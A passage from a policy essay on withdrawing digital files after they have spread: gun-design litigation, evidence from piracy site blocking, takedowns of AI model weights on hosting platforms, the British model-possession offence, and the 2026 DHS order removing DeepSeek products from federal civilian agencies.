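Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, arguing that the demand violated its right to free speech. In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to let the company publish the files. Washington and other states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on July 31, 2018, a day before it was due. His order concerned open publication online, so Wilson began selling the files directly to American customers instead. In 2020 the federal government transferred control of most gun designs to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online. A federal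 appeals court ruled in 2021 that courts had no power to review that transfer. All this litigation concerned who could publish the files from then on and did not address the copies people had saved in 2013.

### From files to sellers and printers

The most important federal restriction on homemade guns has instead targeted companies that sell parts. A "ghost gun" has no serial number, so police cannot trace it to a buyer. Some owners assemble one from a kit of factory-made parts, while others print the main parts themselves. The government can license and inspect kit sellers, but a person with a printer and a saved file may not need a seller.

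In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats some kits and unfinished parts as firearms, so their sellers must have a licence, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. A group of owners, companies and campaigners argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover hobby kits. The Supreme Court rejected that argument on March 26, 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for seven justices that the Act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the ruling leaves room for challenges over particular products. The rule did not require private owners to mark or give up ghost guns they already had.

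The Court's opinion cites police reports of 1,600 ghost guns used in crime in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025). Some of this twelvefold rise may reflect more thorough reporting. The totals combine kit guns with printed ones, so they do not show how many crimes involved a downloaded design. The Liberator files had been circulating for four years by 2017, when the total was still fairly low, so the later rise must have had other causes too, such as kit sales or better printers and designs. Because the figures end before the 2022 rule, they do not show whether it worked.

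States have tried to control both the supply of printable gun files and the printers themselves. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute the files to people without a manufacturer's licence. A California law of October 2025 targets those who knowingly help others make guns illegally, including by supplying digital code. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printer manufacturers to include technology that blocks the printing of gun parts. This requirement would affect new printers first. The state would have to find the printers already in people's homes, as it would with other lawfully bought goods.

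### The shutdown of Megaupload

Economists have measured the effects of copyright enforcement in more detail, because film studios keep sales records and market-research companies track what volunteers do online. One of the largest cases was Megaupload, a "cyberlocker", which is a site where users store files and share links to them. It held 25 million gigabytes of data, much of it pirated film, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Justice Department seized its servers on January 19, 2012, and within days none of the content was available on the site.

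Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied the effect of Megaupload's shutdown on weekly digital film sales and rentals from three major studios in 12 countries. Because film sales jump at Christmas and digital stores were already growing, they compared changes in sales between countries where Megaupload use differed. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with just under 2% in the United States. If the shutdown pushed people towards paid films, sales should have risen more in Spain.

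Weekly sales rose by roughly an extra 2.5% to 3.3% for each additional percentage point of a country's internet users who had visited Megaupload. Across all 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimate that the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern the following winter, when nothing comparable had happened, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. But much of the correlation depends on four countries with many Megaupload users (Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico), so an unrelated change in one or two of them could have affected the result.

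The gain was small relative to the site's audience. About 24 million people in the 12 countries visited Megaupload or its sister site in December 2011, and the shutdown produced 53,500 to 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week, or about one for every 360 to 450 visitors. The figure leaves out other studios, cinema tickets and DVDs, but most former visitors evidently did not become regular customers.

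Within days of the raid, Filesonic and Fileserve, two competing cyberlockers that the US government had not acted against, stopped letting users download files that other people had uploaded. The increase in sales therefore reflects a wider disruption of the market, and closing a less prominent site might achieve less.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

Seizing servers usually requires the cooperation of the country where they are. Blocking a site is easier because a court can order domestic internet providers to stop connecting customers to its address. But the site keeps running, and customers can still visit a copy at another address or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

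British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of the three waves using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. For the 2014 wave they had individual records for 24,620 people, but for the earlier waves the company's privacy rules limited them to averages for ten groups of users.

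The blocks applied to everyone in the country, so the researchers could not compare people who faced them with people who did not. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had never visited them. The non-users lost nothing, so any change in their viewing must have had another cause, such as the growth of Netflix. The researchers attributed any additional change among heavy users to the blocks.

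Each wave of blocking cut visits to the blocked sites by roughly 80% to 95%, but only the two larger waves increased lawful viewing. After the 2012 block, users of The Pirate Bay went more often to other torrent sites, which help people download files from one another, and to VPN services. Their use of paid streaming did not rise for more than a month, if at all. Among people who had used the blocked sites, the 2013 wave raised visits to paid streaming sites by about 8%, and the 2014 wave by 7% to 12%. The 2013 estimate is less certain because it is based on ten groups and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance under the most cautious test.

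Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Most users of The Pirate Bay probably knew another working site and could switch to it in a few minutes. When 19 or 53 popular sites disappear together, a user may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk downloading malicious software, so a paid subscription starts to look more convenient.

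The researchers also considered whether a large wave of blocks reduces piracy by frightening people. Fear of the law should have reduced all kinds of piracy, but in 2013 users made fewer visits to unblocked cyberlockers and no fewer to unblocked torrent sites. Several of the blocked sites were link sites, which list films stored on cyberlockers. Without those lists, fewer people found the films, even though they were still on the cyberlockers. This pattern fits the search-effort explanation well, but the researchers reached that explanation by ruling out fear and did not observe people searching.

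Timing may also explain part of the difference. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the first block, and by 2013 paid streaming had become a much better alternative to piracy. A block on The Pirate Bay in 2014 might have sent more people to Netflix than the 2012 block did.

The 2012 block also seems to have had some effect on piracy. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. Some of this drop would probably have happened without the block, since people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. Visits are also an imperfect measure of piracy, because a user can download several films in one visit. Even so, the other torrent sites in the data replaced only a small part of the lost traffic.

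Lawful viewing rose only modestly after the 2014 wave of blocks, by 0.16 to 0.25 visits to paid services per person per month, or one extra visit every four to six months. The blocks made affected people without a subscription 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take one out.

### Later studies and conflicting results

A German case shows how quickly users can find a replacement. In June 2011 police shut down Kino.to, a link site with 79% of the German market for unlicensed streaming. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared the browsing of 5,000 Germans with that of 15,000 people in France, Italy and Britain. Visits to pirate sites in Germany fell by only 4.5% overall, and there was little sign that people turned to licensed films. Former Kino.to users cut their piracy by about 27%, far less than one would expect from the site's market share. An earlier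 version of the study describes the decline as short-lived.

The shutdown also publicized piracy. People who had never used Kino.to but clicked on news stories about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mostly after reading articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Two large sites and 17 smaller ones replaced the one dominant site, so the next operation would have had more targets.

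A more recent study found that closing a single pirate site increased lawful viewing, although evidence from Kino.to and the 2012 block suggests that such action does not. Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited pirate streaming site, in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and after the shutdown. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites and 6% more visits to Netflix. MegafilmesHD had an unusually convenient Portuguese interface and many films with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing, so how hard a site is to replace may matter more than how many sites are closed. Students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix, presumably because they could not afford it.

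A 2024 working paper applied the British method to India and Brazil. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that lawful viewing increased after all three waves of blocks studied, although visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose in Brazil. A film-industry body published *Measuring the Effect of Piracy Website Blocking in Australia on Consumer Behavior*, which used the same method and also found blocking generally effective.

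| Action | Other piracy | Lawful viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Kino.to shut down, Germany, 2011 | All visits to pirate sites down 4.5% | Little or no change |
| Megaupload shut down, 12 countries, 2012 | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| The Pirate Bay blocked, UK, 2012 | Other torrent sites up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites blocked, UK, 2013 | Cyberlockers down, torrent sites not down | Up 8% |
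| 53 sites blocked, UK, 2014 | Down | Up 7–12% |
| MegafilmesHD shut down, Brazil, 2015 | Similar sites up 20% | Netflix visits up 6% |
| 380 sites blocked, India, 2019 | No significant rise | Up 8.1% |
| 173 sites blocked, India, 2020 | No significant rise | Up 3.1% |
| 174 sites blocked, Brazil, 2021 | Up | Up 5.2% |

Blocking many piracy sites does not always benefit paid services. Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, worked with a telecommunications company in an unnamed country, probably Portugal. They found that internet traffic, which they treat as a measure of piracy, fell significantly, but the use of paid alternatives did not rise significantly. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* reports that streaming services were poorly developed there at the time. This supports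 the idea that timing mattered in Britain. Blocks can reduce piracy by making it harder, but people will only switch to a lawful service if a good one exists.

Nobody has shown that the gains last for years. Danaher and colleagues tracked British users for three months after each wave, and the Megaupload study covers 18 weeks. Reis and her co-authors saw no clear rebound in the months they observed, but the fall in piracy after Kino.to was shut down soon faded. Longer studies are difficult because few people stay in a browsing panel for long. Danaher and colleagues also summarise research on a Swedish law that made it easier to take file-sharers to court. The law raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales then returned to normal because enforcement was lax.

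Most of the favourable results also come from one group of researchers. Their centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives gifts, recently about $1 million a year, from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking. The researchers say they work independently, and they have published results that do not help the industry, such as the failure of the 2012 block. More replications by teams without this funding would still strengthen the evidence.

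None of these studies weighs the benefits of blocking against its harms, which can be considerable. Italy's Piracy Shield system blocks illegal broadcasts of live events, often by the IP address of a server that many unrelated websites share. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) found signs that legitimate services were frequently blocked as well, and the Italian regulator later reversed some of its blocks. TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* found no clear increase in paying customers. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that copyright holders ask for blocks too readily because internet companies and users bear the burden.

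### Availability and use

The British blocks of 2014 barely changed the availability of pirated films but clearly reduced their use. Every film remained on the internet, but visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 88%, and some of their users watched more through paid services. The compliance rate would have been zero by the measure used for gun buybacks, because nobody had to delete anything.

The State Department's 2013 demand was meant to limit the availability of the files, and it failed almost at once. Nobody measured its effect on use, though some people who would have downloaded the Liberator from an ordinary website may not have bothered to look for it on The Pirate Bay. The later rule on kits made one route to an untraceable gun harder but did not restrict the files.

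The same fall in use can prevent more of some harms than of others. Film companies lose money roughly in proportion to the number of people who pirate films, so they benefit when casual viewers give up, even if committed pirates switch to a VPN. With gun designs, the main concern is a small number of people who intend violence. They have more reason than casual film viewers to keep searching, so even a large fall in downloads could leave most of the danger in place.

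Film pirates are also easier to discourage because they keep returning to piracy sites for something new to watch, and a block can hinder them on each visit. Someone who has saved a gun design or a model's weights does not need the site again until they want a newer version.

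## Taking models down from hosting platforms

Companies have tried several times to withdraw model weights that were already public. Meta sent copyright notices after its LLaMA models leaked in 2023, the developer Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned all models of real people in 2025. Each time, other people kept copies online. No government ordered these removals. Britain has since passed a law making it a crime to possess certain models, but the offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

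### Meta's notices after the LLaMA leak

LLaMA was a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Strangers now had the weights, so Meta faced the same practical problem as a regulator enforcing a retroactive restriction. The case is not strictly a retroactive restriction, because people who downloaded the leaked files had never acquired them lawfully.

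The 4chan link was a torrent, so Meta had no central host to ask to delete the files. It could send takedown requests only to ordinary websites. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's GitHub page.

GitHub's response to a complaint from Meta shows how much a cooperative platform can remove at once. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, an agent for the company complained about one repository, llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. The agent added that, based on a sample, all or most of the repository's forks also infringed. A fork is a copy made with GitHub's own tools, so GitHub knows which repository it came from. Because of the agent's statement, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network by the next day, about two and a half weeks after the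 leak.

The figure of 403 may include repositories that helped people find LLaMA's weights without containing them, so it doesn't measure how many copies disappeared. It also excludes anything users had uploaded separately instead of forking. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

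A month later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for the public to download, so most people no longer had a reason to look for the leaked version. Nobody has counted the surviving copies of the original, but a torrent works as long as one participant keeps sharing the file.

Copyright would be a poor basis for restricting most open-weight models. Only the owner can enforce it, and a developer who publishes weights under an open licence has already permitted people to copy them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since the numbers are set by a training program rather than a human author.

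### The disappearance of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. An early dispute over who owned the model led to a takedown request, but Hugging Face kept the model up. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face staff wrote that they did not know what agreements the two companies had. They marked the page as having disputed rights and waited for a formal legal request.

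The page disappeared in August 2024, according to a notice by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai. Another user, ZXC172, who uploaded an archive copy, says Runway removed the page. Runway's motive is uncertain, though IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse images, which would be a good reason to withdraw it.

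A replacement page with the same model was on Hugging Face by September 7, 2024. The model's licence allowed redistribution, so whoever re-uploaded it did not need Runway's consent. The replacement page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, still showed millions of downloads a month in 2025. The table also includes a version for inpainting (redrawing part of an existing picture).

| Re-uploaded model | Monthly downloads, April 2025 | Monthly downloads, November 2025 | Change |
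|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.77 million | 2.36 million | −37% |
| Inpainting version | 3.31 million | 476,000 | −86% |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The April figure for the main model is higher. Automated requests inflate both counts, but a model with this many downloads was clearly not hard to find.

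The removal is unlikely to explain the later fall, because the replacement page was available throughout. By 2025 Stable Diffusion 1.5 was several generations old, and users had better models. A comparison of downloads just before and after August 2024 would be better evidence of the removal's effect, but nobody appears to have published one.

A mirror of the model that the user flishh uploaded to Hugging Face was still up in August 2026. People who did not want to run the model themselves could also still use it. The inference provider DeepInfra had a page for it in September 2025, more than a year after the original disappeared.

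### Payment companies and models of real people

Most of the files that people use to imitate a particular person are adapters, small add-ons that change the output of a larger image model such as Stable Diffusion. Civitai hosted many of them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site, of which 33,804 (15%) were flagged as reproducing a real person's likeness.

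*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) instead searched for models that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity". This search missed models with other labels and included some models of people who did not appear to be celebrities. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of the labelled models in December 2024. One user uploaded 975 in total, while 1,397 users, almost half of the uploaders, shared only one. Banning the most active accounts would therefore have removed many models but left well over a thousand occasional uploaders.

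Civitai acted mainly because it needed to take payments. It first demonetised content showing real people and made it harder to find, but did not ban it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. The site still lost its card processor. From May 23, 2025, customers could no longer buy memberships or the on-site currency used to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

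On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explains that prospective payment partners required the change and that the site had to complete it that week. Civitai also blamed new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

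The payment companies got a large platform to change its rules within days, without a court order and at almost no cost to the public. The resulting ban was much broader than most legislatures would write, since it covered harmless pictures of politicians and actors. In July, a rival site, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions for the same reason, although it called them temporary. Many Civitai users had moved their models there after the May ban, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes creators as running out of easy places to host them.

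Civitai's users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the site first signalled that its rules would change, and sped up after the announcement. Civitai also left the models available to their original uploaders for a short time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Civitai's users had more warning than gun buyers in Massachusetts, who had only a day to react to the state's 2016 notice, and they could save thousands of files for free, while the gun buyers had to pay for each rifle.

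The re-uploads equal about 15% of the 33,804 models in the survey, though this comparison is rough because the two counts come from different dates and sources. It is also a minimum for the share that survived, since it leaves out other sites, private groups and copies on people's own computers. But 5,000 re-uploaded models equal only about two months of uploads at the December 2024 rate. Closing Civitai to new models may therefore have mattered more than deleting the old ones, unless creators published as many elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

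Hugging Face's rules can be harder to enforce than Civitai's. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Hugging Face prohibits content that enables harassment, sexual exploitation or non-consensual sexual material, and enforcement depends on reports and moderation at scale. A moderator applying Civitai's rule only has to decide whether a model depicts a real person, while one at Hugging Face must also judge what the model is for, which is difficult if the uploader gives it a neutral description and no sample images.

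### The British offence of possessing an abuse-image generator

Making or possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse images was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model adapted to produce them was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a specific child, and sell the resulting models to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

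The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for creating these images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers computer programs, electronic files and online services. The offence is much closer to a firearm ban than anything the hosting platforms have done, because it has no exemption for existing holders. Someone who acquired such a model before the offence existed will have to delete it, and Parliament offered no compensation.

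People have a defence if they could not have known what they had, or if they received a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's model if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but much less reason to search for unreported models.

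According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It does not cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it. A lawful user can therefore keep Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their computer, and an offender who deletes an illegal adapter can train another from the same base model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic abuse images.

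The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but ministers have to bring most of its provisions into force separately. The Home Secretary can start the offence in England and Wales by regulations, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide when to start their own versions. In late August, the official text still marked all three as not in force, so nobody could yet have been prosecuted for possessing such a model, though police could still bring charges over the images themselves.

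Legislation on a related offence has moved faster. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, lists measures on "intimate image generators", which include "nudification" apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people, among those that took effect on June 29, 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences in October. As its title suggests, the offences concern people who make or supply the tools, who are easier to find than people who keep a copy at home.

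### How a platform recognises a copy

The simplest way to find a known file is hash matching. A program converts the file into a short string of characters called a hash. Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. A platform can keep a list of hashes for banned files, calculate the hash of each new upload and block any that match. This works even if someone renames the file or uploads it from another account.

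Platforms already use this method for other material. Under rules the British government announced in November 2026, pornography sites will have to compare uploads with a database of known child abuse material, and other platforms will have to do the same for terrorist content. A platform can then remove a match without anyone looking at it, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). British border officials can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, but the scan misses any image that is not yet in the police database.

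Exact matching is less useful for models because people routinely alter them. Changing one weight out of a billion by a tiny amount gives the file a completely different hash, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. Further training changes many weights, compressing a model to fit on a personal computer rounds them, and converting it to another file format rearranges them. Packing the files together also changes the hash. The user hyliu backed up Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a single 15.2-gigabyte archive, whose hash would not match that of any file inside it.

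Many of these changes have nothing to do with evasion. Accounts such as lmstudio-community convert models to run on personal computers, and a list containing only the original hashes would miss those versions. A platform could add the hash of each altered version it discovered, but anyone could create another in minutes.

Exact matching would still catch people who re-upload a file unchanged, as many of Civitai's users presumably did. It takes little compute and is very unlikely to remove the wrong model. Finding altered copies requires tests that compare two models' weights or behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, suggests that the main barrier to using such tests is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

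### Results under the three standards

None of these removals met the strictest standard, which is that no usable copies remain. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have, and these cases support that view. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned to the same platform within weeks, and thousands of models banned from Civitai moved to a larger platform.

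There is little evidence that removal alone sharply reduced lawful use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of monthly downloads and at least one commercial provider the year after its removal. Both it and LLaMA probably lost more users to newer models than to any takedown. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers who withdraw a harmful model offer a safer replacement to speed up users' move away from it. Evidence from film piracy gives this idea some support, since site blocking increased lawful viewing mainly where good paid services existed.

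Removal may have done more to make misuse harder, particularly at Civitai. The site let customers generate images on its own servers, so its ban also affected people without a suitable computer, who could not do much with a saved adapter. People who could run an adapter themselves had to find the archive or another host. The UK AI Security Institute also expects that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, though it cannot reverse the release. These are good reasons to expect some effect, but they do not show how large it was.

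Counts of abusive images cannot show whether takedowns work. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Production evidently did not stop after Runway deleted its page, but the totals depend on where the IWF's analysts look, and they do not show which model made each image. For models of real people, a direct test would compare downloads of the same adapters on Civitai before the ban and on Hugging Face afterwards. Both sites have displayed download counts, but no published study appears to have made this comparison.

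## The 2026 order to remove DeepSeek from US civilian agencies

In the summer of 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove the ones they had. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the order on October 20. Unlike the removals from GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai, which were private decisions, the order imposed a legal duty on the bodies a government can most easily control. An agency could still break the rule without knowing it, because software from an outside supplier may contain DeepSeek's weights under another name. As of early December, DHS had published no compliance figures.

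### Scope and deadlines

The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council of officials from the Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and Commerce departments and other bodies, according to a notice on the government's GovInfo site. The council can recommend that agencies exclude a supplier from future purchases or remove its products from their systems. The council must first assess the risk, consider less intrusive alternatives and notify the company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

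Officials had rarely used this power. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) dates the first public order to September 2025. That order concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, and applied to intelligence agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes much of the DeepSeek order, officially titled Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Its purchase ban took effect immediately and extends to agencies' lists of approved products and to online marketplaces. Agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products "immediately" or seek an exception, but the order sets no deadline for completing the removal. It allows for a period before "full removal", during which it encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems.

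An agency that wanted an exception had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides these requests. The start of the 60 days is unclear. Bot Mutiny gives the order's original release date as July 24, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the secretary's letter to June 26. The period would have ended on September 22 or August 25, both before the public could read the order. Agencies presumably received it directly, but a supplier that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

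The order exempts national security systems and systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence, but separate rules cover some of these. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, one such rule bans the DeepSeek application on intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate.

Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). Hugging Face can keep hosting the weights, and a federal employee can keep a copy on a personal laptop. Officials have discussed wider powers that would apply to private companies, but they did not use them in this order.

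The order also doesn't cover other Chinese models. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi and still comply, although Chinese law gives the government similar access to those companies' data. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the order but wants Congress to go further. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban all "foreign adversary" countries' AI models from federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

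### Which products the order covers

Most of the risks DHS listed arise when people use DeepSeek's own app or website. Those services collect personal information and store data on servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain it. An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers does not send its data to DeepSeek. The main reason DHS gave for removing such copies was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

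The order nevertheless extends beyond DeepSeek's own services to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". How much software agencies have to check depends on what this phrase means, and it could mean several things. The table applies it to products that an agency might buy. No court has interpreted the phrase, so the last column is a judgement based on the wording.

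| Product from another company | Contains DeepSeek's weights? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers | No | Almost certainly |
| Search tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on a US server | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Model made by further training DeepSeek's weights | Yes, altered | Probably |
| Model that merges DeepSeek's weights with another model's | Partly | Probably, but with no clear threshold |
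| Model trained from scratch on text that DeepSeek wrote | No | Unclear |
| Payroll program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | No | Unclear |

The third row describes real products. In 2025 the American companies Perplexity and Microsoft each released a modified version of DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity trained its version, R1 1776, to remove Chinese censorship, and Microsoft named its version MAI-DS-R1. Anyone can run either model without contacting China. If DHS worries mainly about data transfers, it has little reason to ban them, but a ban makes more sense if it worries about hidden flaws in the weights, which further training might not have removed.

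Taken literally, "developed using" would also cover the payroll program in the last row. That reading would be almost impossible to enforce, because finished code rarely shows which tool helped write it. A reading limited to products with DeepSeek's name on them would be easy to enforce but would miss every renamed copy. The most workable reading is probably that the order covers products that run or call a DeepSeek model, including an altered one.

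Members of the House committee had earlier suggested clearer language. They proposed banning federal purchases of AI systems "based on PRC models such as DeepSeek", with exceptions for intelligence and research, according to Wiley Connect's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response*. "Based on" describes a derivative model more naturally than "developed using", and it would probably exclude the payroll program. It still would not settle how much of a merged model must come from DeepSeek for the ban to apply.

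### What contractors must do

A standard clause in federal contracts applies these orders to suppliers. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may not provide a banned product to the government or use one in performing the contract. According to the contracting website SamSearch, DHS orders apply to purchases by civilian agencies, while the Defense Department has its own orders.

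The government does not have to notify each contractor of an order. Contractors must check SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, at least once every three months. A contractor that checked just before the DeepSeek order appeared there could meet this requirement and still not learn of the order for almost three months.

When a contractor finds a new order that may affect its products, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order bans. The clause defines this as a search of information the company already has, with no audit required. If the company finds a banned product, the original 2023 version of the clause gives it three business days to tell the agency's contracting officer. The company must also include the same duties in its subcontracts.

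These duties vary among existing contracts. The clause went into contracts issued after December 4, 2023, according to the National Law Review. Officials must also add it when they extend an older contract, according to a copy of the original rule at Inside Cybersecurity, so an older contract that hasn't been extended may lack it. DHS has since merged more than a dozen security provisions and clauses into four, so newer contracts may use different wording.

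Contractors may keep using DeepSeek for their private customers. The federal regulation published on eCFR does not require non-federal bodies to remove anything, unless they are contractors or subcontractors to which an order applies. Mayer Brown writes that such orders should affect only a company's federal work. Federal work is hard to separate from private work when a company uses the same staff and tools for both. For example, a contractor's programmer might use DeepSeek on a company computer to write part of an agency's website. The agency would receive no DeepSeek weights, but the contractor may still have used a banned product to perform the contract.

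### An example with a renamed model

Suppose a benefits agency pays a contractor for software that summarises letters from claimants. The contractor got the underlying model, LetterBrief, from a small subcontractor, which made it by training DeepSeek's weights further. The software runs on servers in the United States, and DeepSeek's name does not appear on the invoice or in the manual.

The subcontractor's engineers know, or once knew, where the model came from. The contractor knows only if the engineers told it. The agency probably doesn't know, and the monitoring that DHS recommends would not help it find out, because LetterBrief sends nothing to China.

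A technician with access to the model's files could look for signs that it came from DeepSeek. Models usually come with a configuration file that identifies their architecture, meaning how their layers fit together. DeepSeek's largest models have a distinctive architecture, but Moonshot used nearly the same one for Kimi K2, so a match would not prove that the weights came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also released smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on its own model's output, and their configuration files look like those of ordinary Qwen or Llama models. Comparing the weights directly would be more reliable, but if the contractor runs LetterBrief on its own servers, the agency may not have the weights to compare.

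The agency must remove LetterBrief, but it depends on its suppliers to identify the product. Once the contractor sees the order on SAM.gov, it has to search its records and should ask the subcontractor whether LetterBrief uses the banned model. If the engineers kept good notes, they can answer in an afternoon. If the engineer who chose the base model has left and the records list it only as "open-source model", both companies could make the required inquiry in good faith, find nothing and report nothing, and the banned model would stay in use.

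If the companies do identify it, the agency can switch off the summaries the same day. Full removal takes longer. Staff have to delete the weights from the live servers, test systems and backups, including any packaged copies of the whole program. The subcontractor then has to train a different base model to do the same job, which is fairly simple if the subcontractor kept the training data. Finally, the agency has to check the new summaries against real letters, since a different model may leave out details that caseworkers need.

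The subcontractor may keep its own copy of LetterBrief and sell it to a private insurer. The model would therefore remain in use elsewhere even if the agency complied fully.

### Compliance so far

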